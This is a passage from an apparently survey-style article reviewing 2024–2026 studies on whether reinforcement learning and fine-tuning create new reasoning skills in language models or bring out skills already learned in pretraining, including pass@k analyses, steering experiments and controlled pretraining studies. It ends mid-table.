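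The explanation also requires some valid reasoning to appear before RL can reinforce it, which fits the elicitation view better than the paper's conclusion might suggest. Improving familiar steps can nevertheless enable the model to solve a new problem. Suppose a solution has 30 steps, and the base model gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The whole solution will be right about once in 44,000 attempts, so 1,024 samples will probably contain no valid example. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the whole solution will be right about 21% of the time. Whether this counts as elicitation or as learning to solve something new depends on whether one looks at individual steps or whole problems.

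### Problems gained and problems lost

Pass@k can fall overall even when a model learns to solve some new problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems while they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RL. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, while a larger number stopped being solvable.

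They trace the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. During training, the model attempted each problem eight times. If one of the eight attempts is correct, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, so at least one success in 256 attempts is practically certain. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it still narrows the range of solutions the model tries. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

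When Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on the hard tests rose above the base model's. This is good evidence that the crossover results from how developers usually run RL and is not inevitable. It also fits Zhang and colleagues' controlled experiments, in which RL added most at the edge of a model's competence.

A base model's failure to solve a problem in 256 attempts is weak evidence that RL created the skill from nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time. The base model may therefore have already been able to solve some of the problems that appear newly solvable after RL, but at a rate too low for the test to detect.

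### Rewordings, changed numbers and translations

Sampling a single wording may also underestimate a base model that would succeed if someone put the question differently. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, therefore spread their attempts over several versions of each problem. They used 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026 and 40 from AMC 2023. Each problem received 224 attempts:

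- 48 on the original wording
- 48 on three paraphrases
- 48 on three versions with different numbers, and so different answers
- 80 on translations into five languages

A problem counted as solved if any of the 224 attempts correctly answered the version of the problem used in that attempt. The Qwen3-8B test compared the pretrained model, a copy fine-tuned for the study on about 90,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and the model that Qwen's developers released.

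| Version of Qwen3-8B | AIME, one attempt | AIME, 224 attempts | AMC, one attempt | AMC, 224 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 2.9% | 55% | 27.7% | 98% |
| After SFT | 28.6% | 83% | 73.2% | 100% |
| Released | 57.2% | 90% | 88.2% | 100% |

The AMC results look like elicitation of an ability the model already had. The pretrained model could solve almost every problem in at least one attempt, so later training could only make it succeed more often. The AMC problems also predate all the models, so the pretrained model may have solved some of them from memory.

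The base model left room for improvement on AIME. It solved 33 problems within 224 attempts, compared with 50 after SFT and 54 for the released model. Guessing probably contributes to all three figures, since blind guesses would solve about 20% of the problems in that many attempts, but it doesn't explain the rise because each model had the same number of attempts. Pooling attempts across different wordings of the problems doesn't explain it either, since the scores with 48 attempts on the original wording alone were 27%, 72% and 83%.

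This higher ceiling does not refute the claim about RL, because neither fine-tuned version learned by RL. The SFT version imitated DeepSeek-R1, whose solutions could contain methods the pretrained Qwen model would never have produced. The released model learned from larger Qwen3 models, first by imitating their solutions and then from their grades on each token of its own solutions. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every k they tried. The limit they found for RL applies to a model that learns only from its own attempts and a right-or-wrong reward.

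The result does count against the broader argument that all fine-tuning only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, but not conclusively, because 224 attempts can miss a rare ability. If SFT raised the success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 5%, the chance of solving it at least once in 224 attempts would rise from about 20% to nearly 100%, even though the pretrained model could already solve it occasionally.

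Li and colleagues tested one model trained with RL, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which solved 37% of the AIME problems within 224 attempts. The pretrained model solved 15%, and their own SFT version solved 45%. The difference between the RL and SFT versions could be due to chance. The rise from 15% to 37% doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because DeepSeek applied SFT before RL and the comparison leaves out the intermediate model.

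### What pass@k leaves out

Pass@k depends only on the probability of a correct answer. If two models each solve a problem half the time, their pass@k is identical at every k, even if one always uses the same method and the other uses five. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) show in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that this limitation matters in practice. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K problems with RL. A second copy wrote eight solutions to each problem and was trained to imitate its shortest correct one.

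RL lowered the average number of different final answers per problem by 1.3, while imitation raised it by about 0.6. Much of that difference reflects the RL model's higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different answers. Comparing only correct solutions removes this effect, and the RL model's wording was still about 15% less varied. Pass@32 barely reflected these differences in variety, at 96.9% for RL and 97.2% for imitation.

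Two models with the same pass@k may therefore reach their answers in different ways. RL could teach a new method for problems the base model already solved with an old one, and the pass@k curves would not show it. Yue and colleagues looked for new methods by measuring perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text's tokens are, on average, to a given model. For two AIME problems, the RL-trained model's solutions were as predictable to the base model as its own more predictable solutions.

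Two problems are a small sample, and an average over tokens can hide a decisive step. If one token in a 1,000-token solution had a one-in-a-million chance under the base model, it would raise the perplexity by only about 1.4%, even though the model would almost never write that solution.

Rath and colleagues also show why a comparison of training methods needs the base model. On the hardest MATH500 problems, the RL model beat the imitation model when each had one or two attempts, but the base model scored at least as well as both. Imitation training had lowered scores by 3 to 3.5 points at up to four attempts, and RL had made no reliable difference. Without the base model's scores, a reader could mistake the RL model's lead for a gain in ability. The experiment used only one small model, but the same mistake is possible whenever a paper compares two training methods and leaves out the base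 model.

### Steering the base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models to test whether a base model could reason like its fine-tuned version if something prompted the right kind of step at the right moment. They studied nine pairs of base and fine-tuned models. Four of the fine-tuned models were trained with RL alone, four with distillation, and one with both.

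The method has three parts:

1. **Sort the steps.** A small neural network groups the sentences in the fine-tuned model's solutions by the internal activity that accompanies them. This gives 5 to 15 categories of step for each model, the kind of operation in question being, for example, checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. **Find a way to trigger each step.** For each category, the researchers train a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that they add to the base model's internal activity to push it towards that kind of step.
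3. **Combine the models.** The base model writes the solution while the fine-tuned model processes the same text. Where the two predict the same next token, the base model continues unaided. Where they disagree, the fine-tuned model's internal activity determines the category, and the matching vector steers the base model.

For the RL pairs, this steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens. It recovered an average of 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and fine-tuned models on GSM8K and two sets of competition mathematics problems. For the distilled pairs it recovered 11%, while steering a larger share of tokens. The three pairs built on Qwen2.5-32B give the clearest comparison, shown here for MATH500:

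| Training of the fine-tuned model | Base | Steered base | Fine-tuned | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 12% |
| Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 23% |
| Distillation-style SFT, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 23% |

All three fine-tuned models started from the same base model and reached similar scores, so the difference in recovery can't be explained by distillation having a much larger gap to close. Venhoff and colleagues infer that RL mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation also changes the reasoning steps themselves or adds new ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion using a different method. It reports that RL changes which outputs a model tends to produce but not how it internally represents errors in arithmetic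 reasoning.

The fine-tuned model does help the steered one by determining when to intervene and with which vector. So few vectors probably couldn't encode the answers, and control experiments confirm that their content matters. For two of the RL pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing the category at random cut this to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model worse than it was unaided. The experiment shows that the base model can carry out many of the necessary steps, but not that it could have chosen the right moments for them, which on this account is what RL teaches.

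Recovery also varied around these averages. On the two competition sets, the RL pairs with 7 and 32 billion parameters recovered only 49% to 60% of the gap, so much of what RL did for the larger models remains unexplained. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figures for distillation may partly reflect a failure to find good steering vectors, so these figures don't prove that the base model lacked the steps. If RL mainly teaches a model when to check its work or try another approach, that habit could help on other datasets too, but the experiment measured recovery only in mathematics and didn't test whether the same timing works in another subject.

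## Which skills pretraining must supply first

Sampling from or steering a released model can show that it had a skill before fine-tuning, but not where the skill came from. The developers of Qwen and Llama do not publish their pretraining data. If a Qwen base model solves a competition problem once in 500 attempts, it may be combining general skills, or its training text may have contained many similar problems with solutions. If an RL-trained version solves a problem the base model never solved, outsiders can't tell what the base model lacked.

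Researchers can avoid this problem by training small models from scratch on text they generated or selected. They then know what each model has seen, and they can change one part of pretraining, repeat the same fine-tuning and compare the results. The drawback is that these models and problems are much simpler than the ones people care about.

### The same arithmetic in two stories

The diagrams from which Zhang and colleagues build their word problems are graphs. The nodes are quantities, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second quantity is calculated from the first. A program picks the numbers and then turns the graph into text using a template about zoos, schools or film festivals. This invented graph has four quantities:

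| Rule | Value | Zoo story | School story |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 4 | 4 | There are 4 lions. | Hill School has 4 teachers. |
| b = a + 3 | 7 | There are 3 more elephants than lions. | Lake School has 3 more teachers than Hill School. |
| c = 2 × b | 14 | There are twice as many monkeys as elephants. | Park School has twice as many teachers as Lake School. |
| d = c − 5 | 9 | There are 5 fewer penguins than monkeys. How many penguins are there? | Mill School has 5 fewer teachers than Park School. How many teachers does Mill School have? |

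Zhang and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of operations. Both stories need the same three, so a model that solves only the zoo version fails on the other because of its wording, not its arithmetic. The real problems also leave some relations unstated. One gives the total number of schools in a city, and the reader has to know that this is the sum of its elementary, high and medical schools.

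The models have 100 million parameters and start with random weights. Each trains on 10 billion tokens of these problems with worked solutions, then goes through RL on about 200,000 more problems. Their pass@128 scores count a solution as correct only if every step is right.

### Problems just beyond the pretraining range

In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations in all three stories. The model could solve nearly all such problems within 128 attempts. It solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues trained four copies of the model with RL, each on a different range of difficulty.

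On problems with 2 to 10 operations, the range used in pretraining, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of problems it trained on. On harder problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42 points when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range. The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage of training had included. RL on problems with 17 to 20 operations made little progress because the model almost never earned a reward. RL on problems inside the pretraining range also made little progress, since the model had little left to learn from them.

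This could explain why Yue and colleagues found that base models catch up with their RL-trained versions at large k. They tested the models on standard mathematics and programming problems, which pretraining probably covers well, so RL could only make existing solutions more frequent. The explanation is plausible, but nobody can confirm it without seeing the tested models' pretraining data.

The amount of hard pretraining data also affects what RL can add. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of problems near the top of the pretraining difficulty range while keeping the RL data the same. A larger share always led to a better final model. RL added the most when hard problems made up about a fifth of the pretraining data, raising pass@128 by over 22 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. RL can therefore add a lot because the base model had gaps, or little because it was already strong.

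Developers can also fill such gaps during mid-training. Zhang and colleagues held total compute fixed and varied the split between mid-training and RL, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. A combination beat RL alone by 10.8% on problems with 15 to 20 operations. But with larger budgets, RL alone reached the highest pass@128 on those problems, so mid-training was not always necessary.

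### How much exposure a new story needs

The second main experiment tested whether skill at zoo problems carries over to school problems. Pretraining included zoo problems of every length from 2 to 20 operations, but only the simplest school problems, with 2 operations. The share of school problems ranged from 0% to 10%. RL then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems of every length.

When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, RL failed to produce the skill in the school setting, even though half of the RL problems were about schools. At 1%, RL produced it for problems with up to 20 operations. The simplest school problems were apparently enough for the model to apply what it had learned about long zoo problems to schools.

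This is a more generous test than the A/B comparison in the first section, because the RL data included the new story. Two further experiments varied how much of it the RL data contained:

| School problems in pretraining | School problems in RL | Result on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| None, or 0.1%, with 2 operations | 50% | RL fails |
| 1%, with 2 operations | 50% | RL works, up to 20 operations |
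| 1%, with 2 operations | 0% or 1% | Little improvement |
| 1%, with 2 operations | 10% | pass@128 rises by over 76 points |
| 0.1%, with 2 to 20 operations | None | Substantial improvement |

Only the rows with no school problems in RL measure transfer gain as defined earlier. In those rows, RL on zoo problems helped with school problems if pretraining had included a few school problems of every length, but hardly at all if it had included only the simplest ones. So a base model that knows the basic vocabulary of dataset B may still need some training on B before its skill at A helps on B.

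Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the model was reusing zoo solutions with new nouns. They compared the structure of its correct school solutions with the graphs behind the zoo problems. On problems with up to 10 operations, the structures were mostly similar. On longer problems, they differed more, which suggests the model was assembling new sequences of steps.

### Learning to combine known skills

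Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL can combine basic skills once pretraining has supplied them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. If one function removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string, applying them in turn changes "balloon" to "balon" and then to "nolab".

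First they taught the model each function separately. They gave it the function's definition and had it write worked solutions. They then fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions with the definition removed, so it had to remember what each function's name meant. Next they ran RL on different kinds of problem and tested the model on combinations of functions that had not appeared in the RL problems.

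In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, accuracy on combinations of three functions depended on both the training problems and the training method. RL on single functions brought accuracy on those to about 90%, but accuracy on combinations of three stayed near zero. RL on combinations of two raised accuracy on combinations of three from 5% to about 30%, and on combinations of four from 1% to 15%. Repeated fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to the same two-function problems never raised accuracy on combinations of three above 2.6%.

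The effect also grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues saw. On combinations of five functions, the RL-trained model led its starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. Before RL training, over half of the model's failures on combinations of three functions came from ignoring part of the combination. After training, this error disappeared, and most remaining failures came from applying a single function incorrectly.

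The combining skill also transferred to another task. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basics of both Countdown and the string functions, then ran RL only on problems that combined string functions. Its accuracy on three-number Countdown rose from about 17% to 35%. RL on single string functions raised it only to about 20%. A model that had learned to combine string functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely.

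This experiment is good evidence that transfer depends on skills the model already has on the target task, but weaker evidence that RL created the ability to combine them. Llama has almost certainly seen nested function calls in code, so RL may have taught it to use a familiar procedure with functions it had just memorised. Fine-tuning supplied the basic skills here, so the model can learn them in pretraining or later, as long as it does so before RL.

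### When knowing every part is not enough

Qu shows that a model can master every part of a task and still gain nothing from RL on the combined task. The paper proposes two measurements to take before RL. Full-solution support is the model's chance of producing a complete correct solution within a practical number of attempts, which Qu estimates with pass@k. Atomic primitive coverage measures how reliably the model performs each step when given the input and the name of the operation. Its score is the success rate on the weakest step, since one unreliable step can ruin a whole solution.

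If coverage and support are both high, RL can make successful solutions more frequent, which Qu calls amplification. If coverage is high but support is low, the model can perform the steps but rarely completes a solution. Such a task is composition-limited, and the model needs help putting the steps together. If both are low, the task is acquisition-limited, and the model probably needs to learn one or more of the steps first. If support is high but coverage is low, the model may be solving the task in another way, or the tests of the individual steps may be faulty.

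The experiments use two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. Qu taught both operations separately to three small models, gave some copies 100 or 300 worked examples of combinations, and ran the same RL on all copies. The table shows pass@1 on new combinations before and after RL.

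| Model | No combined examples | 100 combined examples | 300 combined examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

All three models performed F and G almost perfectly when each was tested separately. Without examples that combined the two, none of the models solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts, and RL did not help either Qwen model. RL has no success to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails.

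Qu found that Gemma, the apparent exception, had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before RL, with 64 attempts at each. If it solved each of those six only once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts, which was enough to get RL started. A score of zero on a modest test set therefore doesn't prove that RL will fail.

Another result casts doubt on the coverage measurement. Some models learned F separately but saw G only inside 300 combined examples. They scored 1% or less when tested on G alone, yet RL raised their accuracy on combinations from under 1% to between 17% and 40%. Evidently they could use G within a sequence even though they could not perform it alone. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that coverage adds predictive power beyond full-solution support.

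These results help explain why other studies of combination disagree:

- In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each but mostly failed when a problem needed both.
- In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL extended two-part solutions to problems with three to five parts, but only if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part examples.
- In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a model pretrained on chains of symbol replacements learned through RL to solve problems it had rarely solved before, even with many more attempts.

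*Select and Improve* notes that its result is in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues, who gave their model no combined examples before RL. But their model could already solve some combinations, including about 5% of those with three functions, so RL had successes to reinforce. The results may therefore differ largely because of what the starting models could do.

RL may also be more useful for training on tasks that combine skills than for training on each skill separately. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but that training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

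### Starting RL partway through pretraining

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, used natural text and standard mathematics tests instead of invented operations. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way and applied RL to each. The copy saved after 4 billion tokens scored about 2% on GSM8K before RL and about 18% after it. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone did about as well as first applying SFT, with one worked solution per problem, and then RL.

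The model needed surprisingly little pretraining, but about a fifth of the data was mathematics, unlike typical web text. The copy trained on 4 billion tokens had therefore probably seen around 800 million tokens of mathematics. For some copies trained on between 4 and 10 billion tokens, RL succeeded in some runs and failed in others that differed only in their random settings. Bansal and colleagues reported the successful runs, so a developer could reach 18% at that stage but could not count on it.

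On MATH, a collection of competition problems, RL was less effective. A larger model, with 4 billion parameters, started from a higher score but did not gain more from RL. Training a model of the original size on another 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text made the gain from RL substantially larger. Like the controlled experiments, these results suggest that the content of pretraining matters for what RL can add, and that size alone does not make up for missing content.

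RL applied directly to these copies also raised pass@32 on GSM8K. When SFT came first, as is usual, it raised pass@32 and RL then lowered it slightly. Bansal and colleagues infer that SFT, not RL itself, causes the narrowing that other researchers have reported. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up even with models trained by RL without SFT. The results may differ because Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts, and a lead at 32 attempts could disappear by then. Alternatively, the Qwen models they tested may have been pretrained on many worked solutions, which could have had a similar effect to SFT.

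### Skills that are hard to add late

Some missing skills may require much more than a short fine-tuning stage. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Part 2.2 of a series of controlled studies, examined whether a model can learn to correct its own mistakes in grade-school mathematics. According to Allen-Zhu's summary in Part 4.2 (2025), a model pretrained only on error-free solutions did not learn to correct errors, and fine-tuning a small set of added weights did not teach it to. Fine-tuning the whole model worked only if it lasted about as long as pretraining.

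This is strong evidence that a model can need a lot of later training, but the starting point was unusual. Ordinary web text contains many people correcting themselves and one another, which may be why *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* found reflective reasoning in an OLMo 2 model long before any fine-tuning.

Models do not learn every basic skill so readily from web text. Allen-Zhu pretrained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens and tested them on a simple two-step question. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, then names three more people and says which of the first three was born in the same year as each. The model must give the birth year of one of the additional people. Most models scored close to the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years, and only the 8-billion-parameter models of the standard Transformer design did clearly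 better, at about 50%. Inserting 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage.

Allen-Zhu recommends including reasoning examples early in pretraining so that the model learns to use facts as it learns them. The birth-year test doesn't show that waiting is harmful, because it covered only base models, which were not trained on the skill afterwards. The main evidence for starting early comes from the error-correction experiment.

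### Dividing pretraining between facts and reasoning

If pretraining should include reasoning, the next question is how much. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this question under a fixed training budget. Its simplest setting has 64 entities and 8 relations. Each of the 512 facts states where one relation leads from one entity, much like "Anna's manager is Ben". A reasoning example follows several relations in a row and writes down each entity it reaches.

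The model saw every fact on its own, but the reasoning examples used only some of them. Each test question required at least one fact that had never appeared in a reasoning example. A model that had learned to reason only with the facts in those examples could therefore fail, even though it had seen every fact it needed.

A mixture of single facts and reasoning examples worked better than either alone. Longer reasoning chains generally required a larger share of single facts. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because long examples leave less of the training budget for covering all the facts. The best share of single facts also tended to rise when the reasoning examples covered more of the facts. Several neighbouring mixtures often did almost equally well, so the results show how to adjust the mixture but not its exact proportions. Two natural-language experiments, one on mathematical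 text, confirmed that the best mixture depends on the difficulty and coverage of the reasoning data.

### From small models to large ones

The most certain of these findings follows from how RL works. If a model of any size never earns a reward, a method that compares its attempts cannot improve it. A larger model is likely to solve more problems by chance or partial knowledge, so it should get stuck less often, but it can still get stuck.

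The numerical thresholds are much less likely to carry over. Zhang and colleagues found that 1% of pretraining was sufficient, which amounts to about 100 million tokens. Because the experiment kept the total fixed at 10 billion tokens, it can't show whether the number of tokens or their share of the data matters. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would still need only 100 million tokens on a subject if the number matters, but 150 billion if the share does.

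The zero-exposure condition is also more extreme than anything a commercial model is likely to face. A model pretrained only on zoo problems has presumably never seen ordinary school vocabulary, whereas a model trained on the web has, even if it has never seen a particular kind of problem about schools. The failures at 0% and 0.1% are therefore a better guide to how commercial models would handle specialised subjects with little written material than to how they would handle a change from one everyday setting to another.

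There is some direct evidence that small experiments can predict the behaviour of larger models. Allen-Zhu found that a small design change improved learning in models with under 100 million parameters by letting each token draw directly on the three before it. The improvement later held in Transformer models with up to 8 billion parameters. This result is encouraging for controlled experiments in general, but it concerns network design, not the transfer of fine-tuned skills.

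Natural problems are also harder to divide into parts. Qu knew that each string problem used F and G, but a geometry problem may have several valid solutions that need different skills. Qu proposes giving the base model the first steps of a correct solution to such a problem and measuring how often it completes the solution correctly. If a few steps raise that rate a lot, the model can probably carry out the later steps but has trouble reaching them. If it still fails when given most of the solution, it may lack a skill or fact that the remaining steps require.

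## How stored knowledge helps or limits transferred reasoning

A model can give the same wrong answer whether it lacks a fact or a skill. This matters for transfer because fine-tuning on dataset A may teach a way of reasoning that dataset B also requires, but none of the facts needed to answer B's questions.

### A procedure and the facts it needs

A procedure is a way of combining facts, and it stays the same when the facts change. For example, the procedure for answering "When did the band where John Lennon played first form?" is to find the musician's band and then the year it formed. The facts are that Lennon played in the Beatles and that the Beatles formed in 1960.

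If the prompt gives both Lennon's band and the relevant year for that band, the model only has to connect the two facts and needn't have heard of Lennon. If it gives neither, the model has to recall both. When the question is about an obscure musician instead, the model may follow the same two steps but recall the wrong band and give the wrong year, even though its reasoning is as good as before.

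To see how much this can affect a transfer gain, suppose a model carries out the procedure correctly 50% of the time and recalls each of the two facts 60% of the time, with all three independent of one another. It never guesses the answer. If it isn't given the facts, it scores 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 18%. Fine-tuning on another dataset then raises its success with the procedure to 95% but teaches it neither fact.

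| | Facts supplied | Facts withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 50% | 18% |
| After fine-tuning | 95% | 34% |
| Transfer gain | 45 points | 16 points |

Reasoning improves by the same amount in both columns. Without the facts, a model would score only 36% even with a perfect reasoning procedure, so its reasoning can improve a lot while its score on a knowledge-heavy test rises only a little.

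### The same questions in another language

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners*, made this comparison across languages. They fine-tuned four chat models of about 7 billion parameters in English and tested them in nine other languages. One test was StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that depend on several facts. The prompt contained the question alone or with some or all of the facts the dataset lists for it.

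They measured transfer with a ratio:

transfer ratio = (share of the questions answered correctly in English that are also correct in the other language − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing. If a model gets 80 yes/no questions right in English and 68 of those right in French, the share is 0.85 and the ratio is (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 70%.

For every model and language, the transfer ratio was higher when the prompt supplied the facts. In a closer test of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the ratio fell as the model had to recall more facts. Hu and colleagues also wrote problems that need no outside facts, involving arithmetic, rearranged lists of words, and logic about invented entities. On these, the ratio often exceeded 90% for seven of the nine languages and sometimes approached 100%. The exceptions were mostly languages in which the model was weak, such as Arabic and Hebrew for LLaMA-2.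 For versions of Mistral with extra training in Hebrew, the ratio for that language was over 95%.

This is good evidence that procedures can transfer almost completely between languages. The effect of withholding facts is harder to interpret, because the ratio also falls when more of the correct English answers are guesses. A model that knows the answers to 80% of yes/no questions in both languages, and guesses the rest independently in each, has a ratio of 89%. If it knows only 30% in both languages, the ratio is 46%, even though everything it knows has transferred. Hu and colleagues also found that LLaMA-2's internal activity was more similar across languages for fact-free problems than for factual questions. They infer that the model shares its reasoning across languages but stores facts separately for each, though they did not identify the neurons involved.

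Supplying every fact a question needs is also difficult. For "Are you likely to find a crucifix in Karachi?", StrategyQA provides the facts that the crucifix is a Christian symbol and that most people in Pakistan are Muslim, but not that Karachi is in Pakistan. Even simple arithmetic can depend on knowledge. One problem is to find the total number of frogs, given 55 tree frogs, 10 poison frogs and 13 wood frogs. In the French version, the tree frogs are "rainettes" and the others are "grenouilles", so the reader has to know that a rainette is a frog before adding them up.

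### Procedures that work only on familiar material

The distinction between procedure and facts is clear on paper, but a model may learn a procedure that works only for familiar values. Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019), in *oLMpics*, found an early example in BERT and RoBERTa, models that fill in missing words. They built eight reasoning tests and plotted learning curves, which show how accuracy changes with the number of fine-tuning examples. To decide whether pretraining or fine-tuning deserved the credit, they compared each curve with three controls:

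- **No pretraining.** A simpler model starts with word vectors but no pretrained language model.
- **No language.** The input keeps only the essentials, such as "24 [blank] 55", and nonsense words stand for "older" and "younger".
- **Perturbed language.** Nonsense words replace the key words in the sentence.

Pretraining probably supplied a skill if the pretrained model does well after few examples and much worse when the wording is removed from the input, while fine-tuning probably supplied it if the controls learn just as quickly. The largest RoBERTa model compared two people's ages with 98% accuracy before any fine-tuning and stayed near chance in the no-language control, so this skill came from pretraining. Pretraining contributed little on a test of whether statements hold "always", "sometimes" or "never", where the best pretrained model reached 57% and the control without pretraining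 reached 56%.

RoBERTa compared ages with 98% accuracy, but it did well only between 15 and 105, roughly the usual human range, and failed badly outside it. It also did fairly well with birth years, at 76%, but accuracy fell to 12% when the researchers put numbers typical of ages into the birth-year sentence, because the model kept treating the person with the larger number as older. The prompt contained everything needed for the comparison, so the fault was in the model's procedure, even though it appeared only with unfamiliar values.

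The Lennon question comes from the same study. Talmor and colleagues fine-tuned the models first on the individual facts and then on two-step questions. No pretrained model scored above 53%, while the control without pretraining reached 54% and guessing would give 33%. Teaching the models the facts was evidently not enough for them to answer the two-step questions well. These models are far weaker than current ones, but the controls are still useful for testing any claim about what pretraining contributed.

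Wu, Liu and Potts (2021), in *Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models*, kept BERT from using what it knew about words by replacing each word in a dataset with another. For example, "the worst titles in recent cinematic history" became "a engaging semi is everyone dull dark". They then fine-tuned BERT on the scrambled training set and tested it on a test set scrambled the same way.

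BERT kept most of its accuracy when classifying whole sentences or pairs of sentences from scrambled data. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 91% to 84%. On a task that labels the names of people, places and organisations, the score fell from 95 to 74. Pretrained BERT was clearly better at classifying scrambled data than BERT models that Wu and colleagues trained from random starting weights, but hardly any better at labelling it.

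So BERT gained something from pretraining that did not depend on the meanings of particular words, though it may not have been reasoning. The replacements were consistent, so two sentences that shared words before scrambling still shared words afterwards, and shared words are a strong clue when deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing.

### Facts the model has stored but can't reach

A model can also store a fact and fail to use it. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) report in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* that, during training, facts a model learns on one task often fail to appear on others, and that different tasks rely on different sets of parameters for the same fact. A correct answer to a direct question therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can use the fact as a step in a longer problem.

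*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) shows how fine-tuning can make stored facts easier for a model to recall. The test prompts resemble "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon, …". The model has to infer from the examples that the answer should be a country, and then recall that the Parthenon is in Greece.

They pretrained a small two-layer model on an artificial language with 256 subjects, like the landmarks, and eight types of fact about each, such as country or year built. In the pretraining text, 80 filler tokens separated a subject from each fact, and their pattern indicated which type of fact would follow. The model learned to complete this text but scored near zero on subject-fact pairs without the filler.

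Next they fine-tuned the model on pairs involving half the subjects and tested it on the other half. It now gave the right facts for the held-out subjects too. The fine-tuning data did not contain those facts, so the model must have learned them in pretraining. Fine-tuning on a different format, with one to five filler tokens, also worked.

A simplified version of the model helps explain this result. One part of the network selects every fact of the requested type, such as all the countries. Another part removes those that don't belong to the subject, which leaves Greece. Fine-tuning changes how the first part determines the type but can leave the stored links between subjects and facts unchanged. The proof requires every country to appear in the fine-tuning data, though not with every landmark, so it doesn't cover a held-out landmark in a country missing from that data.

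This is a fairly pure example of elicitation, though of facts rather than reasoning. Training on dataset A could also help on dataset B in this way, without improving the reasoning itself, if both datasets require the model to retrieve its knowledge in a similar way.

Writing out a chain of thought can have a similar effect. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that reasoning greatly increases the number of facts a model can recall within several attempts. Most of this gain remained when the researchers turned reasoning off and gave the same model a short list of facts extracted from the reasoning, so much of the benefit came from having related facts in the context. However, invented facts in the reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely.

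### Thinking models on logic, mathematics and knowledge

If reasoning training improves procedures but adds few facts, it should help less on tests that depend heavily on knowledge. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this by comparing "thinking" models, trained to write long chains of thought, with ordinary ones. The eight text models had 4 to 9 billion parameters, and each test had about 350 questions.

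| Test | Main demand | Thinking models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|
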